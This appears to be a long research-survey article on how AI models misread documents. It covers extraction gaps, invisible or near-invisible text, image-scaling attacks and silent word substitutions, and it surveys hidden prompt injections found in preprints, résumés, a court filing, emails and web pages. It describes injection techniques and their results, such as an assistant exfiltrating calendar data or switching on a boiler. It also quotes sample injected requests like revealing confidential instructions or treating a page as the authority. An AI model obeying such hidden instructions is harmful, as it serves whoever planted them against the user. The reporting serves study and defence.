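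Liu and Ming then added harmless filler pages to each file and kept the planted material on the last page.

| Length of file | Replacement text and altered Unicode tables | Hidden text | Reading order | Missing letter information | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 40 or 80 pages | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 pages | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

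The planted page also came last in the 40-page and 80-page files, so its position doesn't explain the jump. Gemini's web chat probably switched from pictures to extracted text at some length between 80 and 120 pages. Liu and Ming couldn't see inside the service and claim only that the results are consistent with such a switch. They speculate that Google wanted to save money, since each page read as a picture adds to the cost.

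Gemini showed the user no notice that anything had changed. Someone who had tested it on a short contract would have had no reason to expect it to read the same clause differently at the end of a long one. Google has since released newer models and may also have changed how the web chat handles long files.

Anthropic publishes a similar limit for Claude. According to its help page, Claude analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. A user can split a long schedule of charges into shorter files so that Claude can see the crossed-out prices. Claude would still receive any hidden text, because Anthropic supplies each page's extracted text alongside its image.

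Sending a model both the text and an image of the page gives only limited protection. OpenAI's interface also sends both, yet Liu and Ming's tests of one-page files found 21 gaps with GPT-5.4 through that interface and 15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's. A model could in principle detect that a paragraph in the text is missing from the image, but nobody had asked these models to check, and an extra paragraph needn't contradict anything on the page. So a company's claim that its model can see the page doesn't show that the model's answers come from the image.

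### Faint text, shrunken pages and sideways scans

A system that reads a page only as an image can still pick up text that people miss. White text on a white background disappears from the image because its pixels have the same color values as the background. If the text is very slightly darker, software may detect a difference in those values that is too small for a person to notice.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes a test of Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity that lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, put text on a page in a colour so close to the background that visitors would overlook it. Comet read the text from the screenshot and treated it as instructions. The researchers couldn't tell whether OCR or the model itself had read the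 text, because Comet's code isn't public.

Resizing can fade fine detail such as the line through the council's £40, because software calculates each new pixel from several old ones. Suppose the line is a quarter of a point thick, or about 0.09 mm. On an A4 page shrunk to 1,568 pixels high, it would be less than half a pixel thick and would probably turn pale grey.

Shrinking a picture can make text appear. The software samples the picture at regular intervals, which can turn a fine pattern into a quite different one. A similar effect makes a striped shirt shimmer on television. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reports making pictures that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions once an AI service had shrunk them. The technique worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant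 on an Android phone, and Genspark, among others.

In Vertex AI Studio, a Google product for developers, the screen kept showing the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user who looked again would have checked the wrong version. In the most serious demonstration, Google's command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an outside address, which depended on a setting that let the tool act without asking the user. The company that ran the demonstrations had to work out how each service resized pictures, and it gives no success rates.

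Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the exact picture the model will receive. The preview would also help when a document contains no attack. A resident who saw that the strike-through had faded from the copy would know to check the fee herself.

Scans can also reach a model sideways. A phone or scanner may store a page on its side, with a note in the file that specifies which way to turn it. A viewer uses the note to display the page upright, but a pipeline that ignores the note passes the page on sideways. Google advises developers to rotate pages to the correct orientation before uploading them and to avoid blurry images. It doesn't explain how much difference this makes, and the advice is hard to follow if a viewer has already turned the page without showing that it was stored sideways.

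### Words that people can read and models can't

People can read text that is partly covered, broken up or printed over other text. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can too, using distorted versions of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and 100 eight-letter English words. The researchers cut the Chinese characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally and joined parts of different characters together. They printed the first half of each English word in red and the second half in green, one on top of the other, so "hardware" became a red "hard" overlapping a green "ware".

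Ten people, all native speakers of the language they were tested on, read every item correctly. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right, even with a prompt explaining that each shape combined parts of two characters. On the English words, GPT-5 had the best score, at 20%. The models recognised "keyboard" in 55.6% of attempts and "hardware" in none, but the human readers reported no real difference between the items that were easy for the models and those that were hard.

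The English prompt may have made the task harder than necessary by telling the models that the two halves had been "diagonally fused together", which isn't how the researchers made the pictures. Scores were still better with this hint than without it. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, and later models may do better. A model that can edit images might separate the red from the green and read each half on its own.

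Few documents contain words like these. The closest everyday examples are perhaps a stamp across a line of type or a signature over a printed date, and the study didn't test either. But it shows that a model's accuracy on clean text is a poor predictor of how well it reads overlapping letters. The result also means that an author could put a warning on a page that people would read and an assistant would miss.

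Subtler disagreements arise when a single character is ambiguous. The Japanese characters ソ ("so") and ン ("n") differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. *Shape vs. Context* (Haraguchi, 2026) asked 30 people and two models to identify 15 shapes that gradually changed from one character into the other. At the point where people were split about evenly, GPT-5.1 never chose "n" in ten attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 40% of the time. Both models sometimes answered "so" even for the clearest "n".

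When Haraguchi placed the ambiguous shape in words that needed an "n", such as the Japanese for "wine", both models mostly chose "n", as people did. Context often resolves an unclear letter this way, but it can't in the serial number on the bakery's oven, where any character is as likely as another.

These misreadings are processing mistakes, which a better model could fix. If a separate OCR program misreads the page and passes the wrong words to the language model, that is a representation gap, which a better language model won't fix.

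### Plausible words in place of printed ones

Knowing which words are likely helps a model read smudged text, but it can also lead the model to change legible text. DAISY measured this in its test on the Canadian inquiry report. It matched paragraphs in Gemini 3.5 Flash's transcription with paragraphs in the PDF's stored text, so that differences in layout wouldn't count as errors. This produced 1,404 pairs of text blocks containing about 70,000 words.

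The two versions differed in 3.34% of words. Most of these differences came from faults in the PDF, such as its incorrect Unicode table and stray hyphens from line breaks, where Gemini had read the page correctly. When the testers checked the rest against the printed page, they found only four changes by Gemini. It corrected two mistakes in the report ("theme" to "them" and "came" to "come"), changed the spelling of a Mi'kmaq place name, and changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac".

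Four changes in 70,000 words is an excellent result, far better than the stored text. DAISY still counts them as defects, because a transcription should reproduce what the author wrote, mistakes included. The testers called such changes "silent normalization" and found them in every tool that used a language model.

| Tool | How it reads | Errors the testers confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
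| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Traditional OCR | 7, or 1 after the testers added French to its language settings | "Résumé" became "Resume" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Vision-language model | 4 | "Mae" became "Mac" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, told to copy exactly | Vision-language model | 0 to 2 per run | "came" became "come" |
| Marker | Several models that work from page images | 7 changed words in every run, plus misread letters in some | "denturist" became "dentist" |
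| PaddleOCR-VL | Vision-language model | About 8 to 12 per run | "disserved" became "dissolved" |
| Mistral OCR | Service built on a language model | One place name wrong 3 to 5 times per run, plus smaller changes | "Portapique" became "Portuguese" |
| Equalify Reflow | Extracted text that Claude edits against the page image | Up to 3 rewordings per run, plus about 260 changed quotation marks | "Highway 4" became "Highway 2" in one run |

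ABBYY's errors mostly involved accents it hadn't been set up to recognise. It kept the report's typing mistakes because it has no language model to replace them with likelier words. The other tools' errors are more worrying, even where there are few of them, because they are harder to notice. A reader can tell that "COvID" is a mistake in extracted text, but "dentist" looks normal. Replacing "Portapique", the community where the events under investigation began, with "Portuguese" could easily lead to a wrong answer about where they happened.

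An explicit instruction to copy the text character for character helped Gemini. Over five runs it didn't change any facts or personal names, and one run had no errors. The other four had one or two small changes each, not always the same ones. Running a tool several times and comparing the results would therefore expose some of Gemini's changes but none of Marker's, because Marker made the same seven substitutions in all seven runs, including those at its more expensive setting.

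These figures probably don't carry over to prices and dates. The testers left out tables and any paragraph shorter than 100 characters, which would have excluded the council's one-line fee. They also used only one report, whose pages were clear. Language helps a model less with numbers, since £62 is as plausible a fee as £52. PaddleOCR-VL turned "11:30" into ":30" in some runs, which a reader could notice, but a reader would have to look at the page to spot the change from Highway 4 to Highway 2.

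## Effects on summaries and answers in experiments

A wrong price in extracted text does harm only if it appears in an answer. In spring 2026, after testing PDF programs, Liu and Ming checked whether such errors appeared in answers by sending documents to seven commercial AI services through their APIs, the interfaces developers use.

### Two ordinary requests

The researchers wrote one-page documents in which the page differed from the extracted text, covering all 25 of their gaps. Some were short news articles, which they asked the model to summarize in two or three sentences for a daily news brief. In one, the page is about a public library reopening after repairs, but an extractor that uses the file's replacement text outputs a different story. For other documents, they asked a question and requested the exact short answer from the text. One page shows the review code "LARK-27", but the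 extracted text has "LARK-27XQ9". Neither prompt mentioned hidden text or asked the model to follow instructions in the document.

Thirteen gaps had a summary document and the other twelve had a question document. Eleven of the thirteen also had a question version, making 36 documents in total. Liu and Ming sent each document to each service ten times, in separate calls. A summary failed if it contained keywords from the planted claim, and an answer failed if it matched the planted answer exactly. They read every failed summary and excluded those in which the model only warned about hidden text. They also ran the 36 documents five times per service with the gap removed, and no planted claim appeared in these 1,260 control runs.

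Every service failed on some of the 25 gaps. Gemini 3 failed on 12, GLM-5.1 on 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15. Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-Long each failed on 17, and GPT-5.4 failed on 21.

The services differed widely in the kinds of gap they failed on, so two services with the same total score of 17 could make quite different mistakes. GLM-5.1 returned text from all 11 hidden-text gaps but failed on only one of the eight font gaps. Qwen-Long was the only service described as failing on all three reading-order gaps, which suggests that its extractor follows the order of the file.

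### What a summary leaves out

A summary can be correct even when the text behind it is scrambled. Suppose an extractor reads a council's price list in the wrong order and attaches each price to the wrong bin. A summary that mentions charges for three kinds of bin would still be accurate, but a resident who asks about the garden bin would get the wrong price. Similarly, if a font error changes a digit in a reference number, the mistake will rarely appear in a three-sentence summary, but it will make the answer to a question about that number wrong.

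Liu and Ming make this argument for including questions. But they tested the reading-order and font gaps only with questions, so they didn't measure how much summaries would have missed.

Their results for Kimi K2.6 do allow a comparison for hidden text. Kimi's file processing removed most hidden paragraphs, so few of them reached its summaries. But when the hidden text was a few characters on the same line as a visible code, Kimi usually returned the code with those characters included. Testing only with summaries would therefore have made its filter seem more effective than it was.

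### One success in ten

The totals count a gap as exposed if the planted claim or answer appeared in at least one of ten calls, so a service that was wrong once counts the same as one that was wrong all ten times.

In practice the rule made little difference. Summaries repeated a planted claim at least once in 69 pairs of a gap and a service, and in at least eight calls out of ten in 65 of those pairs. Answers to questions did so at least once in 100 pairs, and in at least eight calls out of ten in 96 of them. Most of the pairs that failed in fewer than eight calls out of ten had no failures.

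Ten calls are too few to establish a precise failure rate. Liu and Ming give a 95% confidence interval for each result, calculated by Wilson's method. Ten failures in ten calls are compatible with a true rate of 72% to 100%, and eight in ten with 49% to 94%. By the same method, a service that never failed in ten calls could have a true failure rate as high as 28%. When every call fails, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84) for n calls, so it would take about 73 failures in a row to raise that limit to 95%.

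Another limitation is that each gap had only one document per task, which more calls wouldn't fix. Ten questions about one page show whether a service gives consistent answers, but they are weak evidence of how it would read a different page with the same gap, and no evidence of how often such pages occur.

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more documents, with ten Word, Excel or PowerPoint files for each of 21 mechanisms, built using excerpts from financial reports. In one example, an Excel cell contains a formula and a saved result. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, but an extractor that can't do calculations returns the saved 92,874.

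The researchers sent each of the 210 files ten times to GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-doc-turbo and GLM 5.2. The models reported the planted fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service, and in none of 840 trials with clean files. For 826 of the 840 file-service pairs, the outcome was the same all ten times.

They also uploaded every file once to each of seven web chatbots. In 101 of the 147 combinations of mechanism and chatbot, the planted fact appeared for all ten files, and in the other 46 it appeared for none. So a file's wording seems to matter little, at least among financial reports made in the same way. The percentages depend on which mechanisms the researchers included, and would have been lower with more obscure ones.

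### Instructions in the source of web pages

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, planted instructions rather than facts in web pages and asked two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT, for a one-paragraph summary. They built 282 pages, including product listings, news articles and privacy policies. Half were clean, and the rest were copies with an added instruction that visitors wouldn't see, such as one in an HTML comment or in transparent text.

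The researchers judged by hand whether each summary had followed the instruction. Llama followed it on 41 of 140 altered pages (29.3%) and Gemma on 22 (15.7%). The paper elsewhere counts 141 altered pages, which would lower both rates slightly. In one case, an instruction in the page's metadata made a model summarise customer reviews in the voice of a pirate.

Verma and Yadav also used two measures to compare the summaries of each clean page and its altered copy. ROUGE-L counts how many words two texts share in the same order, and SBERT, a model that turns text into embeddings, is used to compare their meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma, and the average SBERT score was about 0.70 for both.

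The hand counts are better evidence than these scores, which are hard to interpret. Llama followed nearly twice as many instructions as Gemma, yet their SBERT scores were almost the same. Two summaries of the same clean page would also differ somewhat, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

Even those counts come from an unusual setup, in which the models received the full HTML source as well as the visible text. Comments and metadata accounted for 29 of Llama's 41 failures and 13 of Gemma's 22. An extractor that keeps only text nodes, like the one in Saxton's test with the bin collection page, would have removed the comments and metadata. It would probably have kept the transparent text, which accounted for most of the other failures. Both models are also small or old by current standards.

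### A sixth problem on a five-question quiz

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a demonstration that combined extra content and instructions in one file. Howard gave an algebra quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked each for a complete answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge.

A second version looked the same on the page, but its extractable text contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. It also contained a request for any AI system solving the quiz to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction based on *The Shining*. Two of the visible questions were in reverse order in the file.

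Both assistants solved the problems on the page of the normal quiz. With the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem correctly and noted that it wasn't on the printed page. Neither identified itself, complied with the signature request or repeated the phrase from *The Shining*. Both kept the visible questions in their printed order.

Howard ran each assistant once on each version, and he says the four resulting answer sheets are too few to estimate a failure rate. They do show that an assistant can notice a mismatch and refuse the hidden instructions, but still let hidden text change its work.

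Whether this was a mistake is debatable. Howard objects that the file enlarged the assignment without the user's permission. But he had asked for a complete answer sheet, and a teacher who reads the note can delete the extra answer in seconds. The same behaviour would be worse without the note, or if the extra item were a payment on an invoice.

### False facts and hidden commands

In Howard's quiz, the assistants rejected the commands and accepted the extra problem. Two runs can't establish a pattern, but there is good reason to expect one. A command to produce a signature is out of place in an algebra quiz, so a model has a clue that something is wrong, but it has no such clue when a contract lists a false fee.

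The experiments can't show whether hidden commands or hidden false facts succeed more often, because Verma and Yadav tested commands on different models and in a different format from the studies of false facts. Liu and Ming point out that the gaps they studied could also carry malicious instructions, but they didn't test whether models would follow them.

A successful command can do more damage than a false fact, because an agent with access to files or email may act on it before anyone reads its answer. Zychlinski's cloaked website, for example, got coding tools to hand over a secret key. A false fact usually does harm only if a person acts on it, as when the bakery's owner pays a £1,500 exit fee she doesn't owe.

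False facts are harder to notice than hidden commands. Readers can tell something is wrong when a summary is written like a pirate, but not when it gives the wrong notice period. False facts also get past defences against commands, so an agent that pays invoices could pay a false total while still following its instructions. They are therefore probably the bigger problem for an assistant that only answers questions. For an agent that can send messages or spend money, both false facts and hidden commands matter.

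### Whether newer models notice

Newer model versions have made only a small difference in the PDF tests. Liu and Ming found that GPT-5.5 failed on 18 gaps, compared with 21 for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. It no longer returned text that was positioned off the page, close to zero in size or squashed to zero height. This probably reflects a change in file processing, since GPT-5.4 on Microsoft's cloud service also ignored all three. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all failed on the same 15 gaps, although Opus is much more capable than Haiku.

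The most recent test is in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, which examined four chat assistants and four coding agents as they were in October 2026. It used five kinds of Office file:

- a report with a hidden claim that a company holds a security certificate
- a manual that gives a pump's pressure limit in a footer, which some extractors skip
- a spreadsheet that displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000
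- a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", which some extractors return with the two parties swapped
- an audit that shows the word "authorized" with a hidden "un" in front of it

The researchers counted a system as misled only if it adopted the wrong reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The table gives the number of misled responses out of ten.

| System | Hidden certificate | Skipped footer | Number format | Swapped parties | Hidden "un" | Overall |
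|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 86% |
| Codex (agent) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Code (agent) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Google Antigravity (agent) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

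Across 400 trials, the systems were misled 64% of the time. ChatGPT resisted both files with hidden text but failed every time on the number format and the swapped parties, where every word and figure was visible.

Claude Code and Antigravity did best because they unpacked the files and inspected the parts, while Copilot CLI and Codex relied on standard extraction. Antigravity, for example, reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. However, it missed the footer all ten times because it never checked it. Direct comparisons between the agents and the chat assistants are unreliable because the agents received a specific request for each file, which made some problems easier to notice, while the chat assistants were told only to summarise it.

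The researchers gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text from four of the files, to test the models separately from their software. All three models gave the wrong answer in all ten trials for each file, and none of their responses questioned the text. They answered correctly every time when given text from clean versions of the files.

A better model wouldn't necessarily have helped. If an honest audit that says "unauthorized" and the altered one produce the same extracted text, no model can tell them apart from that text alone. In the school assignment test, Claude Opus 5 could warn its user about invisible characters because they were in its input. With the four Office files, extraction had removed the evidence of a mismatch.

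A model in that position can only check whether the text makes sense. Claude Opus 5.5 tried this with the spreadsheet, comparing the total with the individual amounts. The extractor had ignored the display format for both, so all the figures were a thousand times too large and the amounts still added up to the total.

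## Hidden text found in papers, résumés, court filings and websites

Outside those experiments, people have hidden text in real documents since at least March 2023. That month, the AI researcher Mark Riedl added white text to his home page, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then gave false information about him, according to Murray's *PhantomLint* (2025). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, credits a similar demonstration from the same month to Arvind Narayanan. Later that year, according to Murray, the press reported that job applicants were trying hidden text on automatic résumé screening.

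### Preprints that asked for praise

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. The instructions were in white or tiny text. According to Search Engine Journal, the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, searched for such phrases on arXiv, which hosted the preprints, and found 18 affected papers. Ten told an AI reviewer to be positive, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined a whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The resulting reviews would probably be the hardest for an editor to spot because they would look balanced. Several papers used identical wording, which suggests to Lin that authors shared it.

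Lin's searches of four other preprint sites and a search for published papers found nothing. He searched by keyword rather than checking a fixed set of papers, so the 18 can't be turned into a rate. Lin calls the number a lower bound. Hidden text helps authors most during review, and they can delete it before posting a public copy, so he could find only papers that still contained it. Murray later found more preprints. He also notes that the organisers of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, found hidden prompts in papers they had originally accepted.

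Nobody seems to have shown that hidden text changed the outcome for any of these papers. The accepted ones may have deserved to get in, or their reviewers may not have used AI. In Lin's own tests, such prompts made no difference when he asked the chatbot for a negative review or critical comments.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) got very different results from Lin's with 100 real papers in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. Search Engine Journal reports that in the version published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026, hidden instructions to be positive succeeded more than 98% of the time with both ChatGPT and Gemini. The preprint's abstract gives success rates of 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini across the hidden instructions tested. The difference from Lin's result may come from what the user requests. A hidden instruction can set the tone when the user asks only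 for a review, but it conflicts with a request for criticism.

One author defended the hidden text as a honeypot, a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI when the rules forbid it. Such rules are common; Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% banned AI from peer review. But he argues that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper. All 18 prompts asked for something that would help the author.

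Another weakness of the defence is that a trap has to produce something a human reviewer wouldn't write, and human reviewers praise papers too. An author who received a glowing review couldn't tell whether the trap had caught a reviewer using AI, and would have little reason to complain.

Murray did find one preprint with a genuine trap, hidden text that asked any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase and change nothing else. Even so, the author could report a hostile review that contained the phrase and not report a favorable one.

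Lin classifies the self-serving prompts as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabrication or plagiarism. He chose this category partly because it doesn't require proof of each author's intent. That seems fair for authors who copied a line they had seen elsewhere, but writing out a whole fake review leaves less doubt about intent.

### One résumé in a hundred

The largest count of hidden text in any one kind of document comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the study and now uses its detectors. The researchers used a program to find text that people can't see and a language model to judge whether someone had hidden it on purpose to influence screening. They flagged 2,030 résumés, or about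 1%.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, more than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advertisement. The study's percentages imply that about 139 résumés contained an instruction, or roughly one in 1,400. Search Engine Journal, however, reported the study under a heading that says 1% of résumés now carry hidden instructions.

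Hidden keywords are also older than AI screening. In the part of the data that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. That fall is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes a noticeable increase in prevalence over the past one to two years. In the other part of the data, the share also fell, from around 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because applications increased.

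Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but I don't think they can be sure of that. They estimate from manual checks that 86.1% of the flags were correct, which would lower the share to about 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they examined 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. By the method Liu and Ming used for their confidence intervals, up to 3.7% of such résumés could still contain it. The real share could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

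The study can't show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. The researchers had no hiring decisions for the résumés, and they chose not to test live screening systems because that could have harmed applicants. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but stopped working once it became common.

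Recruiters also find hidden text by chance. In July 2026 Ya'el Courtney, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, came across it in several applications for a laboratory technician's job. According to Search Engine Journal, the text contained instructions for AI systems to advance the candidate and, in some cases, not to mention the instruction. Courtney's post about it went viral, but it is weak evidence of how common the practice is without the number of applications she read.

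### A motion with too much white space

The best-documented court case involves Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer over alleged privacy violations and discrimination, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion with instructions scattered through it in three-point white type for any AI model to agree with the filing and treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as an error to correct. He later had to explain himself to a judge.

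The court found the hidden text without software. Search Engine Journal reports that the court noticed more white space than usual in the filings, since invisible words still take up room on the page. On 31 July Judge Walter Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Despite the warning, Elliott filed a document on the morning of the hearing with an invisible greeting and a link to a cartoon video.

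Berman (2026) quotes the judge's decision of 6 August at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems because some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and that the later messages were a joke, but the judge didn't believe him.

The hidden text had no effect on any ruling, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but the judge held that the attempt was wrong in itself. A filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and a concealed message also reaches the court, or its software, without giving the other side a chance to answer. He pointed out that Elliott could have addressed any AI system in visible words.

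Connecticut's new court rule on AI didn't cover the case, because the rule requires people to verify what AI produces, while Elliott had tampered with what AI would read. The judge therefore relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings. He also cited a Brazilian decision on prompt injection, which he had read in a translation by Google's Gemini.

As a sanction, Elliott lost permission to file electronically and must now file on paper. The penalty was mild because he can continue his case, and well chosen because printing removes white text.

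An attentive reader found this one case, so it can't be used to estimate how many other filings contain hidden text, particularly in courts where nobody reads on paper.

### Links in emails

The real-world evidence about email in Search Engine Journal's account concerns links, not hidden paragraphs. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a review of AI-related links that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries to influence AI assistants.

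The links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and opened an assistant with a request already filled in. The user expected a summary of the page, but the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored that instruction, it could favour the company in later conversations on other topics. The researchers counted attempts, so the figures don't show how often an assistant's memory changed.

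The only example in the same account of text hidden in the messages themselves is a demonstration. In August 2025, three researchers in Israel showed that Gemini could act on instructions in calendar invitations, emails and the titles of shared documents when a user asked it to summarise the day's schedule. Gemini opened the windows and turned on the boiler in a real apartment. Google had added protections before the researchers published their work.

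### Nonsense, copyright notices and traps on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of instructions to AI systems. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Many of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. After a partly manual check, 12,075 instructions remained, on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) and 285 hosts.

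Site owners had put about 80% of these on their own pages. Most of the rest came from third-party material on the sites, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% came from users' comments. Page counts can exaggerate how many people are involved. One template, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

The researchers added cases from two search engines for internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. They sorted the instructions by purpose, and one instruction could fall into several categories.

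| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Reply with random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Don't train on this page or reuse it |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a given word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authority |
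| Extracting secrets | 13 | Reveal confidential instructions |

Much of the hidden text on websites looks like protest. A site owner who asks a crawler for random numbers only spoils the crawler's copy of the page, and crawlers that ignore a site's stated wishes have given owners a reason to do that. Self-serving instructions, which dominate among preprints and résumés, are a small minority on websites, where only 48 instructions promoted a job candidate.

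About 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors, but a model would not necessarily read all of them. Some 70% of all the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends with a page), and simple extractors would drop nearly all of these. Another 2,703, or 18%, were in the body of the page but concealed by their size, colour or position, and these are the most likely to reach a model as ordinary text. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise a sample of the pages, even small models given plain text followed the hidden instruction in only 8% of runs.

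Google ran its own survey of Common Crawl, searching for typical phrases and then filtering the matches, first with Gemini and then with human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts at promotion, and pages meant to keep AI systems away, including one designed to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Some site owners were trying to help by asking AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

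Cases in the malicious group increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Readers often have to guess why someone hid text in a document. Murray found a résumé with a hidden instruction to write a story about Shrek and Donkey, and a thesis with an instruction to replace every word with "cheater". The first is presumably a joke, or a criticism of employers who don't read applications. The second might be a joke, a protest or a trap for students. A home page with an instruction for AI systems to delete all data could also be a prank, but a system that obeyed it would do the same damage whatever the intent.

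### What the counts miss

Both web surveys searched for phrases that give orders, so they would miss a hidden paragraph that only states a false price or praises a product, which is the kind of text Liu and Ming planted in their experiments. A search for commands alone would have found about 7% of the cases Zhang and colleagues flagged in résumés. The proportion may be different on the web, but the figure of eight pages in a million covers only commands, both hidden and visible, and nobody has made a comparable count of hidden claims.

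The surveys also relied on a public archive, Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A site that cloaks, as Zychlinski's did, would probably have sent the archive's crawler the harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues add that their phrase list could miss instructions that are not in English, use disguised wording or appear inside images.

None of these counts covers gaps that need no hidden text, such as those caused by a wrong Unicode table.

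Counts of hidden text can also overstate manipulation. A person who pastes a job advertisement into a résumé template and leaves it there in white may have meant to delete it. The counts also measure attempts, and AI systems may never have read most of them.

### Traps set by conference organisers

The clearest sign that hidden text changes what people produce with AI comes from organisers who used it to catch reviewers using AI. For ICML 2026, Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, led an effort to put hidden prompts in every submitted paper. Each prompt would lead an AI system to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of about 170,000. A reviewer working without AI would be very unlikely to write both.

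Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in March, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, that the conference had rejected 497 papers without further review, about 2% of all submissions. Their authors were also reviewers for the conference and had broken its rules on AI. The number of these reviewers is 506 in one version of the post and 398 in another.

In all the cases the organisers caught, software extracted the hidden text, a model followed it, and a reviewer submitted the model's output without noticing. Hidden praise in the same papers might have ended up in the reviews just as easily. These cases don't give a success rate because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught.

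Organisers hide text from the same people as the preprint authors did, and by similar means, but this is arguably more acceptable, mainly because their text makes reviews traceable without influencing the verdict on any paper. The organisers also enforce a rule that the reviewers knew about, and they checked each case by hand. Lin, who rejected the authors' honeypot defence, recommends that journals use harmless hidden prompts for this purpose.

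The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes one author, Atito, who found a hidden prompt in the copy of her paper that another conference, NeurIPS, had prepared for reviewers. She calls the method a "poor mechanism" and says using it amounts to blaming reviewers for wider problems in peer review. Shah calls it "viable and feasible".

Another problem with putting hidden text into someone else's paper is that anyone who finds it may suspect the author. A reviewer who is blind might hear a screen reader read the prompt aloud, with no sign that it isn't part of the paper. The trap also depends on a weakness that others want fixed, because it works only while AI systems obey hidden text. A model that warns its user, as Claude Opus 5 did with the school assignments, reveals the trap.

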